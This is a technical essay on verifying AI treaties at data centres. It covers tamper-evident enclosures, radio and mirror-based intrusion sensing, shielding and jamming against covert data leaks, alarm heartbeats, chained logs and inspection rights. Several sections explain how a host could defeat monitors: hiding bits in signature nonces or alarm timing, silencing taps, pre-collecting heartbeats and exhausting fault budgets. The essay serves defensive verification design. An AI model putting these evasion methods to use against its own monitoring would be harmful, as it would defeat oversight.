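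A mesh that erases keys needs power at all times. An enclosure with a physically unclonable function, or PUF, can avoid this by deriving the key from the enclosure's wall. Every wall has slightly different electrical properties because of random variation in manufacturing, and the device measures these properties when it starts to generate its key. A hole in the wall changes the measurements, so the key is lost even if the power was off during the attack.

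Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key can take seconds, so a fast attacker might get in before the device detects the intrusion, unless it has other sensors. They also note that the key, once derived, passes through wires and memory cells that an attacker with laboratory equipment might read. A tap is especially exposed because it signs hashes all day, so its key is always in use. The designer would have to place the wires that carry the key where nobody could reach them without first damaging the wall.

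### Finding a needle by radio

Radio waves reflect inside a metal case, and the pattern that reaches a receiver depends on everything they meet on the way. Staat and colleagues put two antennas in a case, recorded the pattern across frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz, and compared later readings with it. They imitated an attacker trying to reach the circuits by having a robot lower metal needles through holes in the lid.

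In an empty aluminium box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. Detection is harder in a working server because its fans move and its temperature changes. The researchers switched a Dell server between idle and full load about every three hours. They discarded the 30% of frequencies that had varied most when nobody was tampering. Over ten days, the system reliably detected needles 1 millimetre thick at a depth of 40 millimetres.

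That result covers only part of the server. The needle could enter through 170 of the holes, but the researchers limited the long test to 117 of them, in the region where the antennas worked well. Components blocked the radio waves elsewhere, and covering those areas would take more antennas. The system is also weak close to the walls, and probably beneath the main circuit board.

The system may also be too slow for some attacks. It averages ten readings, which take about 2.5 seconds with laboratory equipment or 7 seconds with radio chips that cost less than $5 each, while Petrie and Aarne want a response closer to a millisecond for those attacks. They also note that the published tests used only metal probes. The method seems most useful as a cheap addition to a mesh, especially for a case that technicians need to open, because they can take a new reference reading after closing it.

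More recent work, such as *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), combines anti-tamper radio with a surface whose reflections are adjustable. This is useful under a treaty because a distant verifier can issue challenges that the prover cannot predict.

### A container with 20 mirrors

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, tested this idea on a whole room. They were mainly interested in stored nuclear warheads, which a state might not want inspectors to see very often. Their room was a steel container 6 metres long with empty drums inside and 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors. The procedure has four steps:

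1. The verifier visits once to install the mirrors, and the parties seal the room.
2. The verifier chooses random mirror positions, measures the radio pattern for each combination, and keeps the list secret.
3. Later, from abroad, the verifier sends one combination from the list. The prover's equipment turns the mirrors and must return the new pattern within a short time.
4. The verifier compares the pattern with its own record and never uses that combination again.

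The verifier can mix in combinations that are not on its list, so the prover never knows which answers count. The verifier does not have to trust the equipment in the room, and the prover cannot answer with old recordings because each question is new. An ordinary camera feed lacks this protection, so a prover might play back earlier footage.

Over four weeks, the patterns stayed stable enough for the system to detect a drum movement of about 1 millimetre. Each mirror has at least eight positions that the verifier can reliably tell apart, so 20 mirrors give at least 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, measuring them all would take about 15 billion years.

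A prover could instead measure some combinations and train a neural network to predict the rest. With a million examples, the researchers' network failed to fool the verifier when there were 16 or more mirrors. They estimated that it would succeed against 16 mirrors with about 3 million examples and against 20 mirrors with about 11 million. Collecting 11 million examples takes around eight weeks, so 20 mirrors would protect the device for much too short a time for a treaty. Adding mirrors would extend the protection. If the difficulty kept growing at the rate these two estimates imply, about 37 mirrors would withstand five years of continuous measurement.

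The verifier's list has to be long too. Asking one real question a minute for five years would use 2.6 million combinations, which would take 12 days to measure on site. Using more decoys and fewer real questions would shorten the visit.

The method depends on nothing in the room changing. Technicians replace parts all the time in a hall full of accelerators, so the method would suit a locked cabinet of taps, or a store of spare taps, much better than the data centres that Tobisch and colleagues mention as a possible use.

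### FlexHEG's enclosure and TamperSec

Accelerators are harder to protect than taps because there are many more accelerators and they get much hotter. FlexHEG's secure enclosure would surround each accelerator and its guarantee processor. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path, while a radio sensor monitors the foam's exact shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

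The enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a rack or the whole building. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they depend less on the details of each accelerator. But an attacker who opens one gains access to everything inside, and the more accelerators an enclosure holds, the sooner a failure will force someone to open it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rest can keep working.

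To enforce limits on future use, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. It could discharge capacitors into the chip, permanently close tiny switches built into it, or ignite a reactive material on its surface. Only the switches require changes to the chip. With any of these methods, a false alarm would ruin an expensive accelerator. A tap can avoid this loss by erasing its key, after which the verifier can investigate and install a new key.

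FlexHEG's enclosure is still a proposal. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they wanted a usable result within one to three years, ideally tested by a red team. In 2026 Cankaya still listed tamper-evident enclosures that manufacturers could mass-produce and fit to existing data centres as an open research question. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes the Secure Gateway Device, mentions Happel's tamper-proof accelerator enclosures as an alternative to network taps.

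Cankaya also points to TamperSec, which works on the physical security of AI hardware. He gives no test results for it and warns that published work in this field is probably a small part of what exists. TamperSec's work is therefore not yet evidence that an enclosure would withstand tampering by a state.

### Why the 2026 design still needs guards

Cankaya treats seals, cameras and PUFs as helpful layers, but his design does not rely on any of them alone. He doubts that anyone can soon guarantee that a device will resist a highly capable attacker whose methods the defender does not fully know. He therefore assumes continuous monitoring with cameras, sensors and possibly vetted guards, along with random inspections.

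Petrie and Aarne largely agree about the threat. They conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although they cannot say what it would cost per device. They are more hopeful about devices such as accelerators, where a cheater would have to break into many enclosures without leaving a trace. This helps less with taps, because a site may have only a few dozen and corrupting one could be enough.

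The best argument for relying more on enclosures is that guards and inspectors are themselves a risk. Tobisch and colleagues want as few visits to sensitive sites as possible, because even carefully managed inspections let visitors gather information. Guards are also expensive, since a single post staffed around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, and twice as many if each side insists on its own guards. A good enclosure could let the same guards protect more devices or give them more time to respond. Taps are the natural devices to enclose first because they are small, run much cooler than accelerators and rarely need opening.

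Nuclear inspections already combine people and equipment. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors mostly use simple methods, such as counting items, measuring them with a tape measure and tipping cans to judge their weight. They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to find subtler violations, and leave automatic equipment at some sites, especially where it is unsafe for people to stay.

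Cankaya's survey describes similar levels of inspection for a data centre.

| Inspection | What it can reveal | Burden on the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how much radio leaks from a closed enclosure | Gaps in the shielding | Small enough to check most of the site |
| Opening a server | Undeclared parts, such as extra hard drives | Downtime |
| Comparing X-rays with an approved reference | Differences inside components | Downtime and access to the design |
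| Taking hardware away and destroying it | Devices hidden deep inside other parts | Loss of the hardware |

He is unsure whether even destructive inspection favours the defender, because he does not know how well a state could hide a device. Destroying ten racks at $4 million each would cost $40 million. If the prover had altered one rack in ten, a sample of ten would include at least one altered rack about 65% of the time, and the laboratory would still have to recognise the change.

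### Ways around a perfect tap

Data can leave a building by many routes that the fibre taps do not cover. Radio waves and light pass through openings. Sound travels through air, metal and cooling water, and power cables and pipes carry electrical signals. A monitored fibre can carry extra light that the tap does not measure, and a person can walk out with a storage device. With purpose-built equipment, several of these routes could carry megabits per second.

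Cankaya would start with radio and power cables, because ordinary servers emit signals through both without any hidden hardware. He considers an outer boundary around the whole data centre and smaller ones around individual pods or racks, so that they cannot secretly communicate with one another. Smaller boundaries restrict a cheater more but require more walls and filters.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets an upper limit on what any such route can carry:

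C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. Suppose the verifier wants to hold a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second:

log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

The noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of about −62 decibels (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten). The limit applies however the prover encodes its message, which is useful when the prover's methods are unknown.

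The verifier can reach this ratio by weakening the signal with metal walls and filters, and by adding noise with a jammer. It can also install sensors, so the prover has to keep its signal weak to avoid detection. Jamming would normally keep those sensors from detecting the signal, but the jammer can go silent at moments the prover cannot predict, while the sensors take readings. Alternatively, the sensors can receive a copy of the jamming signal and subtract it. Engineers have done this with ordinary radios and reduced the jamming by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000.

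Cankaya's calculation multiplies the effects of the wall and the jammer. This is right for a receiver in a neighbouring rack, which sits behind a metal sheet but is exposed to the jammer. It does not work for a receiver outside the enclosure, because the wall weakens the jamming as much as the signal. In that case, either the jammer alone must overpower the signal by 62 decibels, or the wall must reduce the signal to 62 decibels below the natural background noise. Some rooms built to a US government standard weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but they do not need the large openings for air, power and fibre that AI racks do.

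### How much a few kilobits can carry

At 5 kilobits per second, a leak within the range that Cankaya would tolerate, a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each would take a long time to leave:

70 billion bytes × 8 bits = 560 billion bits

560 billion bits / 5,000 bits per second = 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years

The target therefore protects much better against model theft and secret training across several machines than against secret use of a model already inside, because such use may require sending out only a little text.

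The target also needs to cover the site as a whole. Cankaya's example enclosure surrounds eight Nvidia racks with 72 accelerators each, or 576 in total. A site with 200,000 accelerators would have about 347 such enclosures. If each leaked 5 kilobits per second, the site would leak about 1.7 megabits per second. Enclosures that held the same model could each send a different part of it, leaking the whole model in less than four days. To keep the entire site below 5 kilobits per second, each enclosure could leak only about 14 bits per second, unless the outer boundary stopped most of the excess.

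Leaks through power cables could be hard to block. Filters on the market block high frequencies well but usually let through a band of several kilohertz, because a stricter filter would waste power. If the band is 10 kilohertz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10 kilobits per second, and a unit's 64 cables could together leak 640 kilobits per second. Cankaya expects jamming to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable, or roughly one to several kilobits per second for the unit.

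### A metal enclosure for eight racks

Cankaya's design uses mostly simple materials. Sheet steel covers at least five sides of the unit, with more sheets between the racks. One millimetre of steel stops the radio frequencies that matter most, so the weak points are the doors and openings. Air, water and cables pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends. Jammers and sensors inside the unit guard against anything that gets past the metal.

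Other parts block other routes:

- Gaps between the racks and soft mounts beneath them stop vibrations from spreading.
- Cooling water falls through the air into a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and would expose a hidden cable.
- A tempered glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up from below.
- At the boundary, the verifier's own converters regenerate the light in each fibre, as the warden does.

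The last measure is cheap for units used only to answer users' questions, because few fibres leave them. A unit used for training could need hundreds of converters, adding several percent to the cost of its servers. Where converters are too expensive, Cankaya would use passive taps and keep their exact sensitivity secret, so that a prover could not be sure which signals would go undetected.

### The price without the guards

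Cankaya estimates that the materials for one eight-rack unit would cost $35,000 to $150,000 if the units were mass-produced, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' $32 million cost. For a site with 200,000 accelerators, the materials would total roughly $12 million to $52 million.

The steel accounts for little of this cost, at most $445 per unit before fabrication. Power filters probably account for most of the cost and much of the uncertainty. Suppliers today mostly make them by hand to order, so Cankaya got his lower figure by doubling the price of the components to allow for assembly and testing.

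The estimate excludes guards and destructive inspections, which could easily cost more than the equipment. Destroying ten racks would cost about as much as the upper estimate for enclosing the whole site. Guards would be an expense for as long as the treaty lasted.

The design came out of three weeks of research, and Cankaya presents it as a preliminary example without a tested prototype. He expects the parties to a treaty to build a prototype and have a red team attack it before they rely on it. That test would have to include working accelerators, because heat, airflow and repairs create most of the openings. Work on the jamming method could start sooner, because Cankaya thinks electrical engineers could test it with little more than household electronics.

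## Alarm channels

Sensors and cross-checks help the verifier only if it learns what they detect. When someone drills into a tap or two auditing computers disagree, the report has to leave a building that the prover controls, over a line that crosses the prover's territory. One of Cankaya's open research questions is what alarm channel would be secure enough against a covert adversary with a state's resources when mutually distrusting processors disagree. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier's hash processor can check whether the prover's relay has changed a hash, but they do not explain how the processor would report a change.

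### What the devices have to report

Each kind of event creates its own difficulty for the device that has to report it.

| Event | What detects it | Why reporting it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens or drills into a device | Sensors in the case | The device has just erased the key it would use to sign the report |
| A hash goes missing or changes on the way | A gap in the verifier's records, or the device behind the second splitter | The prover's relay controls the way out |
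| Auditing computers disagree | The computers that compare results | Nothing may leave the auditing environment without agreement |
| The power fails | Loss of contact | A device without power cannot send anything |
| Radio or sound near the racks exceeds a limit | The verifier's sensors | These sensors may send nothing except an alarm |

Cankaya proposes that radio and sound sensors send only alarms, to keep them from leaking secrets. But such a sensor's silence could mean either that all is well or that someone has cut its cable.

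The cryptographer Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, gives two purposes of authentication: to confirm who sent a message, and to confirm that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it. Cankaya's research note on taps adds that the prover may drop the message, a danger that authentication alone cannot deal with. The verifier therefore needs alarms that the prover cannot forge, suppress, replay or secretly delay. The prover needs to know that the verifier has not invented an alarm as a pretext, and that the alarm carries no secrets.

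### How much the timing can reveal

Suppose a tap may send one alarm a day, at any minute. Even if every alarm is identical, a tap built for spying can encode information in its choice of minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the choice carries

log₂(1,440) ≈ 10.5 bits

By sending one alarm a day, the tap could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 25 days through the timing of its alarms. Allowing alarms to leave only at fixed times reduces the leak but delays the alarms.

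| When an alarm may leave | Most it can reveal in a day | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 10.5 bits | 1 minute |
| Every 15 minutes | 6.6 bits | 15 minutes |
| Every hour | 4.6 bits | 1 hour |
| Every 6 hours | 2.3 bits | 6 hours |
| Once a day | 1 bit | 24 hours |

These figures count the absence of an alarm as a possible message, so even a single daily report can reveal one bit. An alarm that also names one of eight causes reveals up to three more bits.

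A long delay may be acceptable for the report sent abroad, because a government would probably take days to respond to an alarm. Guards at the site need to know within seconds, but a bell or a light is enough for them. One reasonable arrangement would combine an immediate local alarm with a slow report to the verifier's capital, though the prover would have to prevent the verifier's guards from immediately relaying the local alarm to their government. Cankaya's papers do not specify such an arrangement.

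### Silence as an alarm

A heartbeat is a status message sent on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened. It might contain the device number, the time slot number, a status code and a signature, and always have the same length. If a slot passes without a valid heartbeat, the verifier treats that as an alarm. A tap that has lost power or erased its key therefore triggers an alarm, because it can no longer send valid heartbeats.

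Cankaya's research note proposes sending hashes in batches at fixed intervals, in the order of the original traffic, so that a tap cannot hide data in their timing or order. Heartbeats could travel in the same batches. The note also warns that diagnostic heartbeats from the prover's machines can carry hidden data, and suggests sending fewer of them. The verifier's heartbeats can be frequent without this problem as long as they contain no freely chosen values.

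Some heartbeats will get lost by accident. Suppose a site has 50 taps that each send one a minute, or 72,000 a day in total, and one in 100,000 goes missing. The verifier would see about five gaps a week at an honest site. If it waited for three missed heartbeats in a row, it would almost never see a false alarm from independent losses, but the prover could silence a tap for two heartbeats without raising an alarm. In two minutes, a 100-gigabit link can carry 1.5 terabytes, which is enough for a large model.

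How much this matters depends on the type of tap. If an active tap loses power, the link goes down too. A passive tap can fail while the traffic continues, so its link would need either a much stricter limit or a switch that cuts the traffic when the tap stops sending a signal.

A prover might also collect heartbeats in advance. If it could make a tap's clock run fast for an hour, it might obtain several days of signed messages, disable the tap and send them on schedule. To prevent this, each heartbeat can include something that does not exist until the heartbeat is due, such as a fresh number from the coin-flip protocol or a summary of the latest traffic.

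The prover can still replace a specific alarm with an ambiguous one. If a tap sends an alarm that someone has opened its case, the relay can block the message and the prover can blame the silence on a broken cable. The verifier then knows that something is wrong but has lost the evidence of what happened.

### Logs that expose a missing message

A chained log can preserve that evidence. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry:

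hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

H is the hash function, i is the entry's number and eᵢ is the event. The device signs each hᵢ. If entry 42 reports high radio levels near the racks and the prover deletes it, entry 43 won't match the verifier's log, which ends at 41, because entry 43 depends on the hash of entry 42. The prover could withhold every later entry too, but then the heartbeats would stop. The prover would have to destroy the device to hide the event permanently, because once contact resumed, the device could resend the missing entries or inspectors could read them from its memory.

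The chain also makes accidental gaps easier to excuse. If a heartbeat goes missing but the next one continues the log correctly, the verifier can conclude that the tap kept working and only the message was lost.

The tap's signed summary of its traffic hashes serves the same purpose, and Cankaya suggests building it as a Merkle mountain range. The tap hashes its records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only a few hashes remain. It combines these into one value, called the root, and signs a new root at intervals, such as every minute. New records extend the structure without changing the completed parts. The prover can show that a record belongs to a day's log of billions by supplying just a few dozen hashes.

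The verifier could greatly reduce the data it sends abroad by storing the hashes near the site and sending home only the signed roots. A site that produces two million hashes a second generates about half a gigabit of hash data per second, while the signed roots come to well under a megabyte per tap per day. Even if the prover later seized the local store, it could not alter the records without contradicting the roots.

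A log cannot help if the device that writes it is compromised. A prover that has stolen a tap's signing key, or taken control of the tap without triggering its sensors, can produce a valid chain of false entries and send every heartbeat on time, so the alarm channel shows nothing wrong. Only evidence from outside the device, such as a physical inspection or a second tap of a different make on the same fibre, can expose this.

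### Messages that the host can read

Baker and colleagues point out that the prover benefits from monitoring the content of what leaves as well as its quantity. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked for nearly two decades on how to allow this. The problem came from plans for a nuclear test ban under which one country would place sensors in another. The host country wanted to read every message before it left, and the monitoring country wanted proof that the host had not changed any.

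Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the solution, which he calls authentication without secrecy. Suppose a reading is 48 bits long. The sensor adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host receives a different key, which can decrypt messages but not create them. The host can therefore read each message before forwarding it, but a message it forges without the secret key has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in 16 zeros when decrypted.

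Simmons then found a flaw. A cipher could have two secret keys that encrypt the same reading differently, and the host's key would decrypt both versions correctly. The sensor could send the first version to signal a hidden 0 and the second to signal a hidden 1, while the host would see only the agreed reading. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

Digital signatures can hide much more. In a scheme by ElGamal, the signer has a secret number u and picks a fresh random number r for each message m. With a public prime p and a public base ω, the signature consists of two numbers, x and y:

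x = ω^r (mod p)

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The second equation determines y. Anyone can check the signature without knowing u or r. But someone who does know u can solve the same equation for r:

r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1)

A signer who chooses r deliberately can use it to carry a secret message. For example, with p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 7, a signer who wants to hide the number 3 while openly sending m = 9 sets r = 3, which gives x = 10 and y = 9. The signature passes the public test, and an accomplice who knows that u = 7 can recover the 3. Real schemes use far larger numbers. Simmons concluded that several of these schemes could carry as much hidden information as open information.

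Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have required signed messages that the United States could not forge. About ten bits hidden in those messages would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000. This case is behind his puzzle about the prisoners, but some of the history is uncertain. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency thought hiding bits this way would be easy to prevent in practice, and that a reader with knowledge of Cold War missiles doubted Simmons's background story.

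Signed heartbeats can also carry hidden data. ECDSA, a widely used modern signature scheme, needs a fresh random number for each signature, typically 256 bits long. A tap that signed one heartbeat a minute could hide about 46 kilobytes a day in these numbers, roughly 35,000 times as much as it could reveal by choosing the minute of a single daily alarm. Reading the messages more carefully would not expose the hidden data. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* suggests that a subliminal channel of this kind may be the only case in which a sender can be certain that the warden cannot detect the hidden message. The remedy is to use a scheme such as BLS, in which the signer has no random number to choose.

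### Who could forge an alarm

The verifier builds the tap, so it may know the tap's signing key. It could then forge an intrusion alarm at home and accuse the prover. Simmons's later work at Sandia suggests a defence. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) describes a chain of separate authentication channels, one for each party, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. The parties can forge a message undetectably only if all of them take part, and outside arbiters can also check the data.

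In an AI data centre, this would mean that the prover's relay adds its own signature to each heartbeat it forwards. The verifier would need that signature to present an alarm as genuine, and any change the prover made to an alarm would invalidate the tap's signature. If the prover refused to sign, the resulting silence would count as an alarm. This application is an inference from Simmons's work. Simmons assumed a working sensor and dealt only with tampering with its data, so the method doesn't protect against a captured tap.

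An older version of Simmons's scheme could also make it harder to block selected alarms. It used ciphers with one key for both encryption and decryption, so a host that had the key in advance could have forged messages. The host therefore received each key just after the message had gone. Simmons saw this as a drawback, since the host had to trust each message until the key arrived. For alarms it might be an advantage, because the relay could not distinguish an alarm from a routine heartbeat until it had forwarded the message, so the prover would have to block all messages or none. But a dishonest tap could leak one message's worth of data, perhaps 128 bits, before the prover decrypted the message and discovered the leak. A prover with almost no tolerance for leaks might refuse this arrangement.

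### A second line and a post at the fence

Cankaya has not settled where the verifier's end of the line should be. He asks whether a representative of the verifier should be near or inside the prover's facility, and how to protect the link from there.

A second line to the outside would mainly protect against accidents. If each line fails 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, and the failures are independent, both are down for less than three seconds a month. The prover's government can cut both lines whenever it likes, but it would then be much harder to blame bad luck. A satellite link would avoid the prover's cables, but the prover could jam it, and it would put a foreign radio transmitter beside a building designed to let no radio signals out.

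A staffed post at the edge of the site would help more. The fibre from the taps to the post might be a few hundred metres long, short enough for guards and cameras to watch all of it. The post could receive a heartbeat every second, keep the full record of hashes and send home one short report a day. If the line abroad failed, the staff would still know whether the taps were working.

Missile treaties offer a close precedent. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah, to check what came out of the gates. Scher and Thiergart propose similar monitoring for AI data centres, mainly to stop anyone from moving chips in or out. They rate it as highly feasible within two years and expect existing fences and cameras to suffice if both sides can monitor them. Using the same post to receive heartbeats is an inference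 from their proposal and the missile treaties, since they do not propose it as an alarm channel.

The prover would have to treat the post as another possible leak. Its staff should receive only messages that the prover has already been able to read, and the prover could check the staff for storage devices when they leave, as Baker and colleagues suggest for people who operate monitoring equipment. The host can also expel the staff or cut off their phones. The post cannot restrain a state that is willing to act this openly, but it still works against one that is trying to hide.

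### Budgeting for faults

Every method so far treats an unexplained failure as a warning, which gives a dishonest device a way to signal. Cankaya, citing Yen and Joye, notes that a device can leak one bit by deliberately producing a wrong result, because the comparison then fails and no verdict is sent. The timing of a verdict can also reveal information. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on a fault rate above which they will investigate, but he does not suggest a number.

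The right monthly limit on faults depends on how often equipment fails without tampering. Suppose the monitoring system at one site averages two accidental, independent faults a month. It would then exceed a limit of six by chance in about 0.45% of months, or roughly once in 18 years. With 100 such sites, one would exceed the limit about every two months, so a worldwide treaty would need either a higher limit or a procedure that can handle several false suspicions a year.

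A dishonest device could use the whole budget. If it can choose among n time slots in a month and may fail up to k times, it can send at most

log₂[C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] bits

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i slots out of n. With k = 6, the limit depends heavily on the length of the slots:

| When faults become visible outside | Slots in 30 days | Most that six faults can reveal | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
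|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 43,200 | about 83 bits | just over 3 months |
| Once a day | 30 | about 20 bits | just over 13 months |

At these rates, nobody could steal a model, but a device could still leak short secrets, such as encryption keys and yes-or-no facts about how a model works. The prover can protect its keys by replacing them every month, before a device could leak a whole one, but it cannot change a fact about its model as easily.

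The prover could also exploit a budget for the verifier's devices. Because the prover supplies the power, it could cause small voltage drops that make the verifier's tap fail until it has used up the verifier's budget, and then accuse the verifier of spying. A log of the supply voltage would help show where a fault began. The prover needs a budget as well, because its power cuts and repairs create periods when the taps record nothing. Counting these in minutes would make more sense than counting events, since one long outage can hide more traffic than many short ones. The agreement also has to define what an alarm means, because neither budget settles that.

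### Door switches in the test-ban network

The International Monitoring System, a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, is the largest working example of signed data from treaty sensors. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. These suit a treaty with many members because every member can check a signature without being able to forge one. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, added tamper protection, signed commands and a short-term archive at each station, so that data could survive a lost connection.

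According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), each station's equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intrusion. Seismic and other stations that record continuously include the switch's state in their regular data. Stations that measure radioactive particles and gases send a message when the state changes. The International Data Centre in Vienna monitors both the regular data and the messages.

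The continuous stations already use something close to a heartbeat, because if a host cuts the line, the data stop and the centre can see that at once. A message sent only when the switch changes gives weaker protection, because the host might block that one message. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* notes that the particle and gas stations communicate by email, and that every station needs data authentication before it can be certified.

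The stations sign their data with ECDSA, using keys generated inside a security token. If a signature fails, the centre does not use the data to detect explosions. It also requires stations to authenticate commands, including orders to calibrate an instrument, because a forged order could blind a station during a nuclear test. The station software also reports state-of-health data (readings about the condition of the equipment). It runs at more than 100 sites, according to the CTBTO, which builds and operates the network.

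Harris, in *Station state-of-health monitoring with the Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS)*, shows a display of state-of-health data with adjustable thresholds for good, marginal and bad readings. In his example, one channel has a high percentage of bad readings for "Vault Door Opened". An intruder, a technician or a faulty switch could cause such a reading, and operators need the history of the signal to tell which.

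Sandia National Laboratories describe the network's second line of defence against captured stations, in which analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its readings with those of other stations. An explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so a host that falsified one station's data would still have to explain the readings from the others. *Putting the CTBT into Practice* adds that different kinds of sensor can back one another up, as when seismic stations on land detect signals from the sea.

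An AI data centre has no neighbouring stations to compare with, because a computation in one building leaves no trace at another. The comparison would have to come from inside the same site, for example between two taps on one link or between the recorded traffic and the electricity used. This is an inference from the test-ban network, and the substitute is weaker because the prover controls the whole site. Secrecy is also a smaller problem for the network. Its stations measure the ground, air and sea, and treaty members share the results, so a few bits hidden in an ECDSA signature would matter much less there than at a site with a secret AI model.

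The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers another partial precedent. It leaves cameras and radiation detectors running between inspections, and some of them transmit state-of-health data so that staff can find a failed instrument before the next visit. But the agency reaches its overall conclusions about a state roughly once a year, by comparing several streams of information (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). A gap in monitoring does more lasting damage at an AI site, because inspectors can often measure nuclear material again after a camera fails but cannot do the same for a finished computation unless somebody recorded it.

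The closest match to a tap's alarm is a Sandia design for small sensors such as door switches, motion detectors and cameras. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) requires each sensor to sign all data at the source, number every message and destroy its private key when its enclosure detects tampering. Brotz and colleagues also built a fast, low-power signing circuit on an FPGA, the type of chip that designers favour for taps. The numbering reveals a missing message only once a later one arrives, so a sensor must also report on a schedule for anyone to interpret its silence.

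### What AI designs specify so far

The designs for AI data centres cover the routine path much better than the alarm path.

| Part | Status in Cankaya's papers | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Getting hashes out through the prover's relay | Specified, but not tested in hardware | Simmons's messages that the host can read |
| Fixed schedule | Proposed for hashes, with no format for status messages | Continuous data from test-ban stations |
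| Proof that no record is missing | Suggested, using signed Merkle roots | Numbered messages in Sandia's sensors |
| Fault budget | Proposed, without a number | None among these systems |
| Verifier's endpoint | Open question | Inspection posts at missile factories |
| Alarm when devices disagree | Open question | None among these systems |
| Secure power for taps | Open question | None among these systems |

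Engineers could test heartbeat formats, slot lengths and chained logs now, with a few computers and some fibre. They could also let a red team control the relay and the power supply, as a prover would. Choosing a fault budget will take longer, because it requires months of records from honest devices, and nobody has yet run a complete monitoring system.

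## What the agreement must settle about inspection, faults and accusations

An alarm shows the verifier that something is wrong at a monitored site, but not who caused the problem or what either government may do about it. The parties have to agree on how to settle those questions before the first alarm, because afterwards each will favour the explanation that suits it. Cankaya regards the meaning of "investigation" as partly a political question and leaves it out of his design.

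### Inspection rights in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted the text of a much stricter treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict AI research, possibly for decades. Several of its rules on inspection would also suit a narrower agreement:

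- Within 120 days, each state moves every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) into declared facilities and submits a register, which it updates at least every 90 days.
- Inspectors can reach the sites quickly, for example within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.
- States give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors may watch the move.
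- A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have supervised its destruction.
- Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site.

These clauses cover accelerators, and monitoring devices need their own. The verifier would want the right to install a tap on every link that crosses the boundary, to swap any tap without notice, and to send a random share of them to a laboratory for destruction. Requiring fourteen days' notice would defeat the purpose of a surprise swap. A ban on removing storage devices would also prevent the verifier from taking a suspicious tap away, unless the treaty exempted devices whose memory both sides had destroyed.

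The agreement also needs a rule for repairs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that AI chips often fail, and that each repair puts the monitoring at risk unless an inspector watches. The paper leaves the cost of this to future work. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a site with 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 interruptions a day. If half of them required someone to open a server for an hour, inspectors would spend 48 hours a day watching repairs, or six eight-hour shifts. That is affordable, but it means foreign inspectors would always be in the building.

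### Guards, records and lost revenue

Cankaya suggests guards of diverse backgrounds but does not specify nationalities. If each side supplied one guard, the two could watch each other, but nobody could break the tie if they disagreed about what they had seen. A third guard from another country could do so, if both governments accepted the choice.

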